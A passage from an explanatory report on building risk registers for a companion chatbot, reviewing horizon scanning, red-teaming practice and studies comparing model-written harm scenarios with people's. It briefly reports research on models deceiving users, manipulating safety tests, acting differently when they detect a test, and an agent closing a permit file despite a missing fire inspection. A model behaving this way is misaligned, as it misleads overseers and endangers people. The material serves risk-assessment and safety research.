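The right bar depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Keeping an item on a watch list with a trigger takes a few minutes a year, so the low bar works for that step. If investigating an item takes a day, the company can't investigate all 90, so a higher bar makes sense there. A company that judges its scanners by how many of their warnings come true will push them toward the bottom row.

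In a real scan, the column of misses is blank. Some misses are items that a participant submitted and the group rejected. The team can count these later if it keeps the rejected items, but published scans usually describe only the issues they selected. The 2026 conservation scan, for example, describes the 15 issues its panel chose but not the other 73 it scored, so readers in ten years' time can check only the chosen ones. Other misses never reached the scan, so it has no record of them. To find them, someone has to list the changes that later mattered and search the old files for each one. The biofuels case is a miss of this kind, and conservationists know about it only because Sutherland looked back.

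### Scanning with language models

Software can read far more than 26 people can, so it should miss fewer signals. In mid-2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future of thinking* (2025) reports that two-thirds already used AI in some part of their work. Many respondents worried that models produce fabricated information and rely too much on existing knowledge.

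A modest use of AI is to sort search results. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools from a British center that scans for new medical technologies. One sends a list of queries to Google News, removes duplicates and ranks the articles. With the other, an analyst marks a few relevant documents, and the program moves similar ones to the top. The analyst reads those, marks more, and repeats.

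The researchers replayed 12 finished scans to measure how much reading the sorting tool would have saved, compared with reading in random order, for an analyst finding 95 percent of the relevant documents. The basic version saved 56 percent on a set of clinical trials of AI technologies. On news about quantum technologies, it saved almost nothing. After reading half of those articles, an analyst would have found only 53 percent of the relevant ones.

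In a live scan, the analyst also doesn't know when they have found 95 percent of the relevant documents. When Schmidt and colleagues added a statistical rule for deciding when to stop, the saving fell to about 20 percent. Even a true 95 percent would cover only the relevant documents in the pile and leave out everything the queries failed to retrieve. A query needs words that someone has thought of, so a search for "companion chatbot" and "suicide" would not have found the care home.

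A harder task is to have a model name the signals itself. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on developments that had already become important, so misses could be counted. The team took 25 established topics in AI research and searched older papers for ideas that were rare at first and then spread, such as language models that look up documents before answering. Software proposed 125 candidates, and two researchers checked them, which left 66 signals. Seven AI systems then had to name early signals for each topic, using only evidence from before 2024.

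On average, the best system's top ten answers included 18.5 percent of the known signals, and the worst system's included 8.4 percent. Many wrong answers were on a related subject or at the wrong level of detail. More searching helped only up to a point. One research agent found 6.6 percent of the signals without searching, 18.2 percent with up to eight search rounds, and 10.4 percent with no limit.

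The systems' false alarms are harder to judge. Two people examined 100 answers that matched none of the known signals. One judged 57 of them plausible and the other 49. The list of 66 known signals may be incomplete, and the systems may be better than their scores. But a plausible signal may never develop into anything important, and accepting every plausible answer will quickly fill the watch list.

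The results could also overstate how well the models did, because some had learned from texts written after 2023 and could only be told to ignore them. Models newer than those tested, which included GPT-5.4, may do better. The study gave no human experts the same task, so it can't show whether people would miss fewer topics. It also concerns research topics, which are documented in papers, whereas the first sign of a new harm may be one post in a forum for carers.

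People have also begun to submit AI-written items to human scans. Before the 2026 workshop, Sutherland and colleagues noticed that someone had used generative AI to prepare two of the issues. They examined both more strictly than the rest, and neither reached the final 15. Two items are too few to judge AI-written submissions by, and the extra scrutiny may have lowered their ranks.

The chatbot company could run a better comparison at little cost. A model would read news, draft laws and forums every week and propose items, each with a link to its source. Someone would open every link to check that the source exists and supports the item. The company would then mix these items with those from staff and hide where each came from until scoring ended. After a year or two, it could compare how many of the model's items and how many of the staff's had reached their triggers, and check whether the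 changes described in rejected items had happened anyway.

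## Turning red-team findings into scenarios

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a product fail or cause harm, in order to learn how it can. Red teaming examines the product as it is today, while horizon scanning looks for changes outside the company. A company can use red teaming to test a scenario already in the register or to search for new ones. These uses need different instructions, and only the search is meant to add scenarios to the register.

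Suppose the chatbot company wants to test the scenario in which the crisis filter misses a veiled mention of suicide. Testers write 200 such messages, and the company counts how many the filter misses. This gives it a better estimate of how likely the scenario is, but adds no new entry to the register. In an open-ended search, testers would instead use the chatbot for two weeks, each in the role of a particular user, and report anything that could lead to harm.

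*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarks, which measure only kinds of harm that someone has already defined. Microsoft's red team also explores the harms that new AI abilities make possible. In one operation, it showed that a criminal could connect a persuasive language model to speech software and run scams by voice.

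Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies' public frameworks scored above 10 percent on feeding red-team findings into risk models, though Amazon's and G42's mention that red teaming may reveal new risks. A developer could therefore follow its framework fully while its engineers fix each failure without adding it to the risk models.

### From one transcript to an entry

Suppose a tester plays a young woman who wants to lose weight. On the fifth evening, the AI persona tells her it is proud that she skipped dinner again. An engineer could block that sentence within an hour, but the company would have learned almost nothing.

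The tester first finds out how general the failure is by repeating the conversation, because a model can answer differently each time, and then changing one detail at a time. The persona also praises a student for going a third night without sleep and a man for giving up his blood pressure tablets. It seems to praise persistence with any goal a user sets. That description is broader than one sentence about dinner but narrower than "flattery", which would cover half the register. The tablet case needs a different control, a check on medical statements, so it gets its own entry.

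Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each finding by the system, the actor, the methods used, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be an ordinary user who means no harm. A register also needs the setting and a list of what nobody tried.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The persona, its memory and its reminders, in text |
| Actor | A user with an eating disorder |
| Setting | Alone, late in the evening, every day for weeks |
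| Weakness | The persona praises persistence with any goal the user sets |
| Path to harm | It praises each missed meal, and its reminders keep her to the plan. She stops eating with her flatmates, who would have noticed. The crisis filter flags nothing, because she sounds cheerful. She collapses at work. |
| Not tried | Voice calls, other languages, teenage users, the next model update |

The tester saw only the praise. The entry should mark the rest of the path as inference so that someone can check it with a doctor. The setting matters because the same output can be harmless elsewhere. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that one model could help with creative writing or summarize patients' records, and that its mistakes would be much more dangerous in the second job.

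A failure that the tester can rarely reproduce still belongs in the register. If users have 3,000 conversations of this kind each night and the persona fails in one of every 1,000, it fails three times a night on average.

The last row is the easiest to leave out. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recommends that reports name the significant areas of risk that a team knowingly did not probe. Otherwise, a reader who finds no entry about voice calls can't tell whether the team tested them and found no problems or never tested them.

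### Why testers find the same failures

Telling people to look for anything harmful may not produce a wide search. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) explains that open-ended testers tend to drift toward failures that are familiar or easy to produce, especially if they are rewarded for harms that are easy to identify. In a 2024 review of six exercises, Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept returning to one area of risk because it quickly gave results, so harder areas may have gone untested. If a chatbot company pays a bonus for each harmful reply found within an hour, it will get plenty of obscene replies, but testers will have little reason to spend five evenings posing as someone on a diet.

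Who is on a red team also affects which risks it explores. In the six exercises, members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. Experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail. The chatbot company would benefit most from giving a large group of ordinary people open instructions and plenty of time, but none of the exercises did this. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red-teamers, found that few used research on users to decide which harms to look for, although one described a team that included users.

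Bengio and colleagues add that the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly change what a team finds. A tester who sends the chatbot a single message can't discover what its memory does after a month. One who tests only the rented model, without the gift shop, won't find the scenario in which a user runs into debt.

The best evidence on red-teaming instructions comes from Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each to target three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. An AI attacker used each set against five models, making 22,500 attempts in total.

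Attempts to elicit psychological harm succeeded 21 percent of the time when the instructions named only that broad category, 16 percent when they named a narrower one and 23 percent when they named a specific harm. For physical harm, more detail slightly lowered the success rate. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as the 1.31 from changing the model under test. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise can't rule out harms its instructions never mentioned.

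The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many unlisted harms they revealed, and raising one can lower the other. Instructions with examples had a success rate of 22 percent, against 14 percent for those without, but examples might still narrow a search, as they did for the engineers who copied the flaws of a sample design. The comparison is also weak because each of the five templates either had examples or lacked them, so some other difference between the templates could explain the gap.

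### STAR's assigned combinations

STAR, which Weidinger and colleagues developed at Google, gives each tester a specific assignment instead of an open invitation. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of Google's models. A program wrote each person's instructions using up to five parameters. It randomly picked the safety rule the model should break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. The tester chose the topic. The chatbot company could do something similar by assigning testers the 16 combinations from its morphological field.

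For half the attacks on a group, the testers belonged to that group. Two other people then judged whether the model had broken the rule. These raters usually belonged to the group too, or were medical workers or fact-checkers when the rule required it. If their ratings differed widely, a third person read both raters' reasons and added a rating.

The conversations covered the assigned subjects, mainly gender stereotypes, racism and medical topics. They were no more tightly clustered than conversations from two exercises with more open instructions, which clustered around other subjects, such as help with crime in one and passwords in the other. The comparison used existing datasets, so differences in the models and testers used may have contributed to this result.

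In STAR, judges from the targeted group considered the rule broken in 45 percent of conversations. The paper gives two figures for judges outside the group, 30 and 39 percent, and the higher one fits its other results better. The difference between insiders and outsiders was clear for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Testers from the targeted group were no more successful at producing harmful output than other testers. A register team therefore has good reason to ask affected people whether an output is harmful, but STAR offers no evidence that testers from the targeted group find more scenarios.

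Testing combinations of race and gender revealed a pattern that separate tests would have missed. The model produced more stereotypes about some groups of women of color than about white men, although it was not significantly worse about any one race or gender.

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the three exercises with real conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. By their counts, conversations about advice and recommendations made up 30 percent of the flagged conversations but only 0.4 to 1.3 percent of the red-team datasets. Some flagged conversations were probably annoying rather than harmful, and STAR was designed to test particular rules. Even so, a company that relied on any of these exercises would have barely tested the subject its users complained about most. The chatbot company should read its complaints before it writes instructions for testers.

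### A thousand scenarios, no new category

Since STAR, researchers have automated more of the work. Two systems from 2026 start from a taxonomy of risks and generate test scenarios for each category. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that use tools. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models pursue aims of their own, for example by deceiving users or manipulating safety tests.

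| | Jia and colleagues | Kumarage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | 5 dimensions, 16 subcategories | 7 categories, 20 subcategories |
| Starting material | 7 scenarios by experts per subcategory | 2–3 handwritten templates for each pairing of a risk with a type of scenario |
| Generation | A model writes 100 candidates per subcategory | A model writes one scenario at a time without seeing earlier ones |
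| Filter | Model scores and fixed rules keep 60 of each 100, limiting similar ones | A second model checks six criteria and sends weak drafts back for revision |
| Final number | 1,072 | 1,052 |
| Human check of scenarios | Two annotators rated a sample | Two experts rated 70 |

In one of Jia and colleagues' scenarios, an agent manages building permits. A summary lists a building as having passed every inspection, but the original records show that it still needs a second fire check. A user mentions an approaching deadline and keeps pressing the agent to go ahead, and the agent closes the file. This scenario is nearly a register entry. It has an actor, a setting and a weakness, and lacks only the harm, which here would be a fire.

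Kumarage and colleagues' filter includes an automatic matching rule that compares the meaning of each draft with that of approved scenarios. The rule also tags recurring plots, such as one in which the monitoring happens to be offline. The tags help catch two stories that differ in every surface detail but test the same thing. A register team could use such tags to find duplicates.

The human experts rated the scenarios an average of 2.34 out of 3 on whether they gave a model a real opportunity to misbehave, while a panel of three models rated them 2.92. One of those models had also generated the scenarios.

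Neither system can add a category. Jia and colleagues began with 16 subcategories and ended with the same 16, each containing 67 scenarios. The first of Kumarage and colleagues' six criteria is whether a draft tests its assigned risk, so a draft about a different danger would fail, even if that danger were important. People can extend the taxonomy, but they have to think of the new category themselves. If the chatbot company generated 67 scenarios for each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains, it would have 1,608 scenarios but still only 24 subdomains. Both teams acknowledge that their taxonomies are incomplete. An easy improvement would be to save the drafts that fail as off-topic and have a person read them.

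These suites work better for testing scenarios already on the list. Jia and colleagues tested 12 agents and judged 47 percent of all runs unsafe, and 78 percent of those in which the agent had misleading information. Figures like these can help a company decide which entries to deal with first.

### When a red team finds nothing

Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when a team has limited access or resources. They also cite doubts about whether red teaming gives reliable and reproducible results.

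If testers hold 300 conversations and see no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent, by the same reasoning that gave Kaplan and Garrick's upper bound. With 50,000 conversations a night, that rate would produce 500 failures. This estimate assumes that testers talk to the chatbot as its users do, and it covers only failures that a tester would recognize.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Kumarage and colleagues found risky behavior in 71 percent of scenarios with GLM-4.7 but only 14 percent with its successor, GLM-5. They can't tell whether the newer model is safer or better at recognizing tests. An entry should therefore stay in the register even if a test finds no risky behavior, with a note of who ran the test, how and for how long.

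### Security theater

Feffer and colleagues (2024) argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or what a report should contain. All six exercises they reviewed found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only three of the exercises published examples of the harmful behavior, and none disclosed its full cost. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that current efforts concentrate on technical flaws in models and are only a small part of what safety requires.

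Defenders of red-teaming can point out that every exercise in the same review revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue from experience with more than 100 products that human testers find product-specific failures and help define new kinds of harm. However, they are describing their own team's work and have no count of what it missed. They also accept that securing an AI system is never complete.

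Red teaming can't prove that a system is safe, as its critics say, but its defenders are right that it is a useful source of scenarios. One good finding justifies a search, even if the next team would have found something else. Red teaming becomes theater when a company deletes an entry from its risk register, or tells a regulator that a risk is low, because its testers found nothing.

### Harms that no output contains

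Some harms occur without any bad output for a tester to find. For example, a widower might talk to the persona every evening and get kind, sensible replies each time, but after a year he has stopped seeing his friends. Two weeks of testing would be too short to show this, and someone reading the full transcript might not notice it either. The company would have to follow real users over time and ask them about the rest of their lives.

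Other harms appear only when many people use the product, so a tester who checks replies one at a time would miss them. Suppose the persona tells tired users in a small town that it is fine to stay in tonight. The advice is reasonable for each of them, but the local choir loses a third of its singers and closes, and people who never used the chatbot lose their one evening out.

Harm can also depend on an institution. For example, the persona might give a suicidal user the correct number for the local crisis team, but the team no longer answers at night because the council cut its budget. A red-teamer would mark the reply as a success unless the assignment included calling the number at night.

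## Language models as scenario generators, compared with people

A language model can describe harms that no tester could observe, such as the closing of a choir. Given only a description of the product and an instruction to list what could go wrong, it can write a hundred scenarios in a few minutes for very little money. Several recent studies compare such lists with lists written by people, and three of them cover companion chatbots. The models easily produce more entries than people do, but it is much harder to establish how many of those entries a team would otherwise have missed.

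Researchers began building tools that use language models to generate harm scenarios in 2023. AHA!, by Buçinca and colleagues, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write short stories about the people an AI system might harm, based on a description of the system and the ways it could misbehave. *Farsight*, by Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), was for people still drafting the instructions for a new AI product. It displayed news reports of related incidents beside the draft and used a language model to suggest uses, affected people and harms, which the user could edit. After using it, the 42 people in the study were better at identifying harms on their own. ExploreGen (2024) generated possible uses of a technology together with their risks, and RiskRAG (2025) helped developers report the risks of a model. Govers and colleagues point out that all of these tools were designed for people working alone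 rather than for teams.

### From one prompt to a network of roles

In the simplest design, someone describes the companion chatbot in a single prompt, tells the model to answer as an expert on AI risk, and gets a list. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used much narrower prompts. They took 2,078 tasks that people do at a computer from an American government database of occupations, and for each task asked a model for up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm, which produced 8,356 scenarios. The chatbot company could likewise prompt separately about reminders, refunds, the memory store and the night shift.

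Other designs give several copies of a model the same product description but assign each a different role or attitude, such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic". Researchers call these copies agents, although they can't act without a prompt. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) had such agents fill in a Futures Wheel, ring by ring. An agent might write that lonely users talk to the AI persona instead of going out, then that local clubs lose members, then that a town has fewer places where people meet.

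For the experiment with 11 teams, Zhou and colleagues generated the AI starting list with a network of AI agents playing stakeholders. Their program starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. Each agent names other groups that the product affects, the program adds agents for those groups, which name more, and software merges near-duplicates. For a companion chatbot, this added roles such as parent and clinical pharmacist. The program links agents according to which agent named which, and each agent reads only the risks from agents linked to it before adding its own. The best-scoring arrangement was a "small-world" network, in which a few long links join tight clusters.

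The program then ranks the risks by the position of the roles that raised them. One ranking favors roles with many links. Another favors roles that connect otherwise separate groups, using betweenness centrality, which measures how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others.

### Agents, experts and lay people

Fröhling and colleagues applied their design to four products at different stages of development: a companion chatbot, a soft toy that answers children's questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. Six agents, each with a different attitude to AI, worked through three rounds without seeing one another's answers. They then sorted their final consequences into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. The researchers ran this procedure 30 times per product.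 The average run produced the fewest consequences for the toy (86) and the most for the griefbot (110). After sorting and removal of duplicates, 27 risks remained for the toy and 47 for the griefbot.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 lay people each filled in a Futures Wheel alone, and 36 of these 84 people could ask an AI tool for help. Another 170 experts then rated a set of the agents' risks, and a further 120 rated the people's risks. Neither group knew where the risks came from. Seven senior specialists also rated both kinds of risk and, in interviews, discussed the agents' lists for the toy, the griefbot and the dying app.

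The experts considered 93 percent of the agents' risks systemic, meaning they could affect society widely. The senior specialists considered about 75 percent systemic. Without AI help, experts listed 7 to 17 risks per product and lay people listed 14 to 20. Raters considered all seven of the experts' risks for the dying app systemic, but at most half of the others. The risks people listed scored lower than the agents' for novelty but higher for likelihood and severity.

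The lists also differed in style and scale. The agents wrote in an official style about effects on society, predicting for instance that lawsuits over griefbots would overload courts worldwide. Lay people described direct threats to individuals, such as losing a job or someone using the dying app against an unwilling person. The senior specialists often connected individual and societal effects, for example by suggesting that griefbots might make people talk less about death.

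Some of the gap is probably due to wording. The agents' instructions required them to end each chain with a systemic consequence, and a model follows such an instruction more consistently than a person jotting down notes. A large-sounding consequence also isn't necessarily useful in a register. One of the 21 risks that Fröhling and colleagues list for the companion chatbot is that trust in mental health systems collapses nationally, so fewer people seek care. The entry doesn't explain how one product could cause this. None of the 21 mentions a missed suicide warning, a wrong dose or a user under 18.

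Several of the 21 also overlap. Three predict, in different words, that worsening mental health will burden health services. The automatic step for removing duplicates was evidently lenient, since it removed only 2 of 27 risks in one run the researchers examined. A team that counted the remaining entries would overestimate how many distinct risks the agents had found.

The senior specialists set aside some of the agents' risks as too vague or too general. One dismissed data breaches because they could happen with any AI product. They also added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was harming them, and neither the school nor the police heard of it. That risk has a victim, an event and a missing control, so it could go into a register almost unchanged. But the specialists had the agents' lists, and several said this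 spared them from starting with a blank page. It is therefore unclear how many of the 19 they would have thought of without the lists.

### The risks that no practitioner named

Zhou and colleagues report that their network produced more novel risks than a single prompt or a set of personas without a network.

| Design | Novelty, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Single prompt | 2.32 |
| Several personas, no network | 2.98 |
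| Small-world network, five fixed roles | 2.36 |
| Random network, roles added by the agents | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, roles added by the agents | 3.48 |

All three networks in the table rank risks by betweenness. With only five roles, the small-world network did no better than a single prompt. Letting the agents add roles raised its score by 1.12 points, while switching from a random network to a small-world one added only 0.26. The chatbot company could probably get most of the benefit by asking a model who else the product affects and prompting it once for each role it names.

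However, the scores leave out any machine-written risk that practitioners hadn't also named. Zhou and colleagues compared the machine-written risks with 244 that practitioners had named in workshops. For each of the 244, software picked the five most similar machine-written risks, and a person decided whether any of them matched. Only the 108 practitioner risks with a match, or 44 percent, counted toward the scores. The result therefore shows that the network was better at recovering the practitioners' less obvious risks, but not whether it found any they had missed, which is what a register team most needs to know.

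Some risks with high novelty scores are familiar. Unhealthy reliance on the chatbot, raised by a "parent" agent, scored 5 out of 5, although the researchers acknowledge that this harm is documented. A "policy maker" agent raised the failure to notice a user in crisis, which scored 4 but should be among the first entries in any companion chatbot's register.

The other 136 practitioner risks had no match in the output of any design. A company that relied on these models alone would have missed more than half of the risks that 45 people identified in eight sessions. The true overlap between people and models may be lower, because some of those sessions had an AI tool. A better experiment would also have raters score the model-written risks that matched nothing on the practitioners' list, and count how many were plausible and specific.

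In the experiment with 11 teams, those that started from the machine's list named 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for those that started from the practitioners' list. Zhou and colleagues call this difference substantial but report no statistical test. The style of the lists may explain part of it, because specific sentences give a team more to build on. The machine's list included warnings that the chatbot might miss signs of danger and that users could take medicine incorrectly after misunderstanding its advice, while the practitioners' list had entries as brief as "possibilities of scams". Rewriting the practitioners' list in the same style as the machine's and repeating the experiment would show how much of the difference is due to style.

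Still, none of the practitioners' 20 entries covered the missed crisis or the medication error. This is modest evidence that a model can remind people of serious scenarios, even well-known ones.

### Simulated stakeholders

An agent playing a parent has no experience of being one, so it can draw only on what its training text contains about parents. Zhou and colleagues warn that this may produce caricatures of marginalized groups. They advise companies never to submit such output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from real people.

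A chatbot user's sister reported that the company's customer support refused to discuss her brother's account. A language model playing the sister could invent the same refusal, and the company might find the idea useful, but the invention would be no evidence that customer support had ever refused anyone. The company would have to check its own records before entering the scenario in its risk register as more than a possibility.

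Role-play is more useful for deciding whom to ask. If the "pharmacist" agent writes a good scenario about a misread dose, the company has a reason to pay a real pharmacist for an hour. Zhou and colleagues also suggest this use: if an agent in a given role identifies many severe risks, that can justify the cost of recruiting people with that experience.

### A familiar chatbot and an unfamiliar kidney system

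Govers and colleagues tested whether a model helps people who are already working together. In ten workshops, 54 people discussed either a companion chatbot or a medical AI that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Some teams had a tool that could suggest risks, sort notes into groups and look up related incidents.

For the chatbot, teams with the tool produced 48 percent more items, counting benefits and mitigations as well as risks. The number of risks rose by only 20 percent, from 80 to 96. Raters found these risks more plausible and more severe, but hardly more novel (1.83 against 1.80 out of 3). For the kidney system, the number of risks rose from 42 to 46. Raters found these risks clearly more specific to the product and the mitigations clearly more effective, but the other ratings did not clearly improve.

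The researchers conclude that a model makes participants' existing expertise more useful. All the participants in the chatbot workshops used such products and could tell a good suggestion from a poor one, but few people know how hospitals allocate kidneys. This explanation is plausible, but models' training data probably also contains far more about chatbots than about kidney allocation, and comparing only two products can't show which explanation is right. Either one counts against using a model to replace missing specialists.

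Teams that used the tool for the chatbot also felt less anxious about the product (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5) and more comfortable using or recommending it (2.74 against 1.97), although the chatbot was no safer. Some of the comfort may have come from having mitigations available, but a reassured team may also stop looking for harms too soon. One participant admitted that the group was less critical of the tool's suggestions when time was short.

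An early version of the tool added ideas every five to seven minutes without being asked. Participants found this intrusive and even patronizing, and preferred to get hints on request. In the later version, participants used the model most when they had run out of ideas or time, and liked it best for sorting notes.

The risks people identified in these workshops were more systemic than the AI's, while Fröhling and colleagues found the opposite. The different instructions probably explain the contradiction. Govers and colleagues limited the tool's suggestions to 10 to 15 words and wanted risks that developers could fix, while Fröhling and colleagues led their agents through three rounds toward effects on society. Neither result shows that models are naturally better or worse than people at foreseeing systemic harm.

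### Novel to whom?

La Malfa and colleagues had 45 workers from ten occupations each rate ten of the generated scenarios for their own occupation. A second model, made by a different company, rated all 8,356 scenarios.

| Average score, out of 5 | Workers | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The researchers suggest that the judge recognized patterns from its training text. Both sides could be right, because an idea that researchers have discussed for years may be new to a nurse. The two groups also rated different samples, since the workers saw only about 100 distinct scenarios.

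Neither score shows whether a scenario is missing from a team's own register. The model gave higher plausibility scores, which is a reason to let people decide what to add.

### Why the lists converge

A model that has to name one harm tends to name a typical one, so its answers can each be sensible but together leave out whole subjects. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) demonstrated this with GPT-4, now an old model, and 514 descriptions of AI systems from news articles. Problems of governance, such as a lack of accountability, made up 7 percent of the harms in the articles but less than 1 percent of GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 named no harms from AI-generated content and no accidents with autonomous systems, though the articles described both. Economic harms, such as job losses, made up 25 percent of its answers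 but 10 percent of the harms in the articles.

Switching models may not help much, because developers train them on much of the same text. Fröhling and colleagues tried three models from two companies, and all three left out environmental harms almost entirely. The researchers attribute this to the structure of their prompts as well as the training data. Every agent received the same description, definitions and output format, which makes answers more alike even when the personas differ.

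The number of distinct risks and benefits leveled off after about 20 runs. This shows that repeating the same prompt would add little more, not that the list was complete. Waste from discarded electronic toys, for example, was still missing from the toy's list until a senior specialist mentioned it.

The workplace study had a similar problem. Besides the 8,356 generated scenarios, La Malfa and colleagues collected 233 from real incidents and a study of failing AI agents. The real incidents required a category for geopolitical and security risks, but none of the generated scenarios fell into it. A different prompt might have filled this gap, since prompts about single office tasks steer a model away from geopolitics. But someone looking only at the generated scenarios would not have known the category was missing.

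Models can also make people's ideas more alike. Govers and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that generative AI made individual work more creative but reduced the diversity of the whole collection, and Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), who found that ChatGPT made brainstormed ideas less diverse. If the chatbot company's six workshop participants all consulted the same model beforehand, the combined list might shrink even if each sheet improved. Govers and colleagues are reassured that their AI-assisted teams had more ideas with the same average uniqueness. But raters judged uniqueness by how specific each idea was to the product, not by how much the ideas differed from one another, so ten versions of one very specific risk would also have a high average.

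Researchers have tested several remedies.

| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same prompts again | Fröhling and colleagues | Few new items after about 20 runs |
| Give agents different attitudes | Fröhling and colleagues | A wider mix of risks and benefits, but still no environmental risks |
| Use a larger model | Fröhling and colleagues | About 50 percent more consequences per run, with almost none environmental |
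| Let agents add stakeholder roles | Zhou and colleagues | More novel risks, among those that practitioners had also named |
| Train a model further on news reports | Allaham and Diakopoulos | The missing subjects appeared, but 9 to 15 percent of the answers were not harms |

Fröhling and colleagues also propose, but did not test, asking the model about each category of harm by name, giving it technical documents, and letting people supply the first ideas. Asking by name takes little effort and should work well for a subject like electronic waste, but it can't help with a category that nobody has thought of.

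### Which models the studies used

All of these figures depend on the model, and the named ones that wrote risks date from 2025 or earlier.

| Study | Model that wrote the risks |
|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, plus versions of GPT-3 and Mistral-7B with further training |
| Govers and colleagues | GPT-4.1 |
| Fröhling and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, with short trials of GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 |
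| La Malfa and colleagues | GPT-4o mini |
| Zhou and colleagues | Not named |

Cost influenced some of these choices. Fröhling and colleagues picked GPT-4.1 mini partly because a run with GPT-5 cost about 75 times as much. Companies can now use much stronger models, which may have enough knowledge of transplants to help the kidney teams and may write full chains of events where the older ones wrote headings. It is less clear whether their answers will be any less typical. In its trial, GPT-5 wrote more but left the same gap, which is weak evidence that they won't be. The chatbot company can test this for its own product by giving each new model the same description and counting how many of its additions reviewers keep.

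### People first, model second, people last

The company's staff, outside experts and users should write down their scenarios before anyone consults a model. This keeps the model's suggestions from anchoring their ideas, and it gives the company a list to measure the model's contribution against. The company then saves a dated copy of that list. Suppose it holds the 31 scenarios from the workshop with six people.

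One person now runs the model without showing it the register. They describe the product and its setting in the prompt, including the night-time use, the false ages and the six reviewers. They ask for chains of events that include who gets hurt, what the chatbot does and why nobody stops it. They vary the prompt by role, part of the product and kind of harm, and name the subjects that models tend to omit. They then repeat the process with a model from another developer. They show a model the register only after these runs, and ask it to suggest what is missing. The register team should store the output of each step separately, with the model's version, the date and the prompt.

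Suppose this yields 150 chains. Software can suggest the closest existing entries for each, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues, but a person applies the matching rule. Ninety duplicate existing entries or one another. Two people who know the product judge the remaining 60, mixed with a few that colleagues have written, without being told which are which. They ask whether the scenario could happen with this chatbot and whether it needs a control that the company lacks. They accept 14, send six to outside specialists and reject 40, with a reason for each. A chain in which national trust in mental health care collapses goes on the "does not fit" page because neither judge can name the steps leading to the collapse.

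One of the six scenarios that go to specialists concerns a woman with diabetes who uses the chatbot's reminders for her insulin. She flies west, her phone's clock moves back five hours, and the chatbot reminds her again about a dose she has already taken. She is tired, trusts the reminder, and injects a second dose. A pharmacist confirms that this could be dangerous. An engineer then changes the clock on a test phone, sees the reminder appear a second time, and adds the scenario to the register.

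## Estimating how many scenarios are still missing

The chatbot company's list didn't include the second insulin dose until a model suggested it, and another source might reveal more missing scenarios. Nobody can count the scenarios that no one has thought of, but the overlap between separately written lists gives some indication of how many there are. As with the hospital teams, the less two lists overlap, the more scenarios both teams have probably missed.

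Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a pond. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked. A marked fish is easy to recognize, but two people can describe the same scenario in very different words, so the company has to work out which entries on its lists describe the same scenario before it can calculate anything.

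### Matching the lists

Suppose a team of company staff lists 60 scenarios for the companion chatbot, and a team of outsiders lists 50 without seeing the first list. Someone removes duplicates within each list and any scenario that could not happen with this product. The company then writes down its matching rule, here the strict one that requires the same hazard, group of people and failed control, and decides a few borderline cases in advance.

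Two people apply the rule separately. There are 60 × 50 = 3,000 possible pairs, so software can suggest the most similar ones. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) used a common technique that converts each text into a list of numbers and scores how closely two lists point in the same direction. They counted a score of 0.8 or more as a match. Two descriptions of a pocket sewing kit scored 0.82, while a heated mug and a desk lamp scored 0.36. They warn that converting the texts with a different program could give dramatically different results, so people still have to decide which pairs match.

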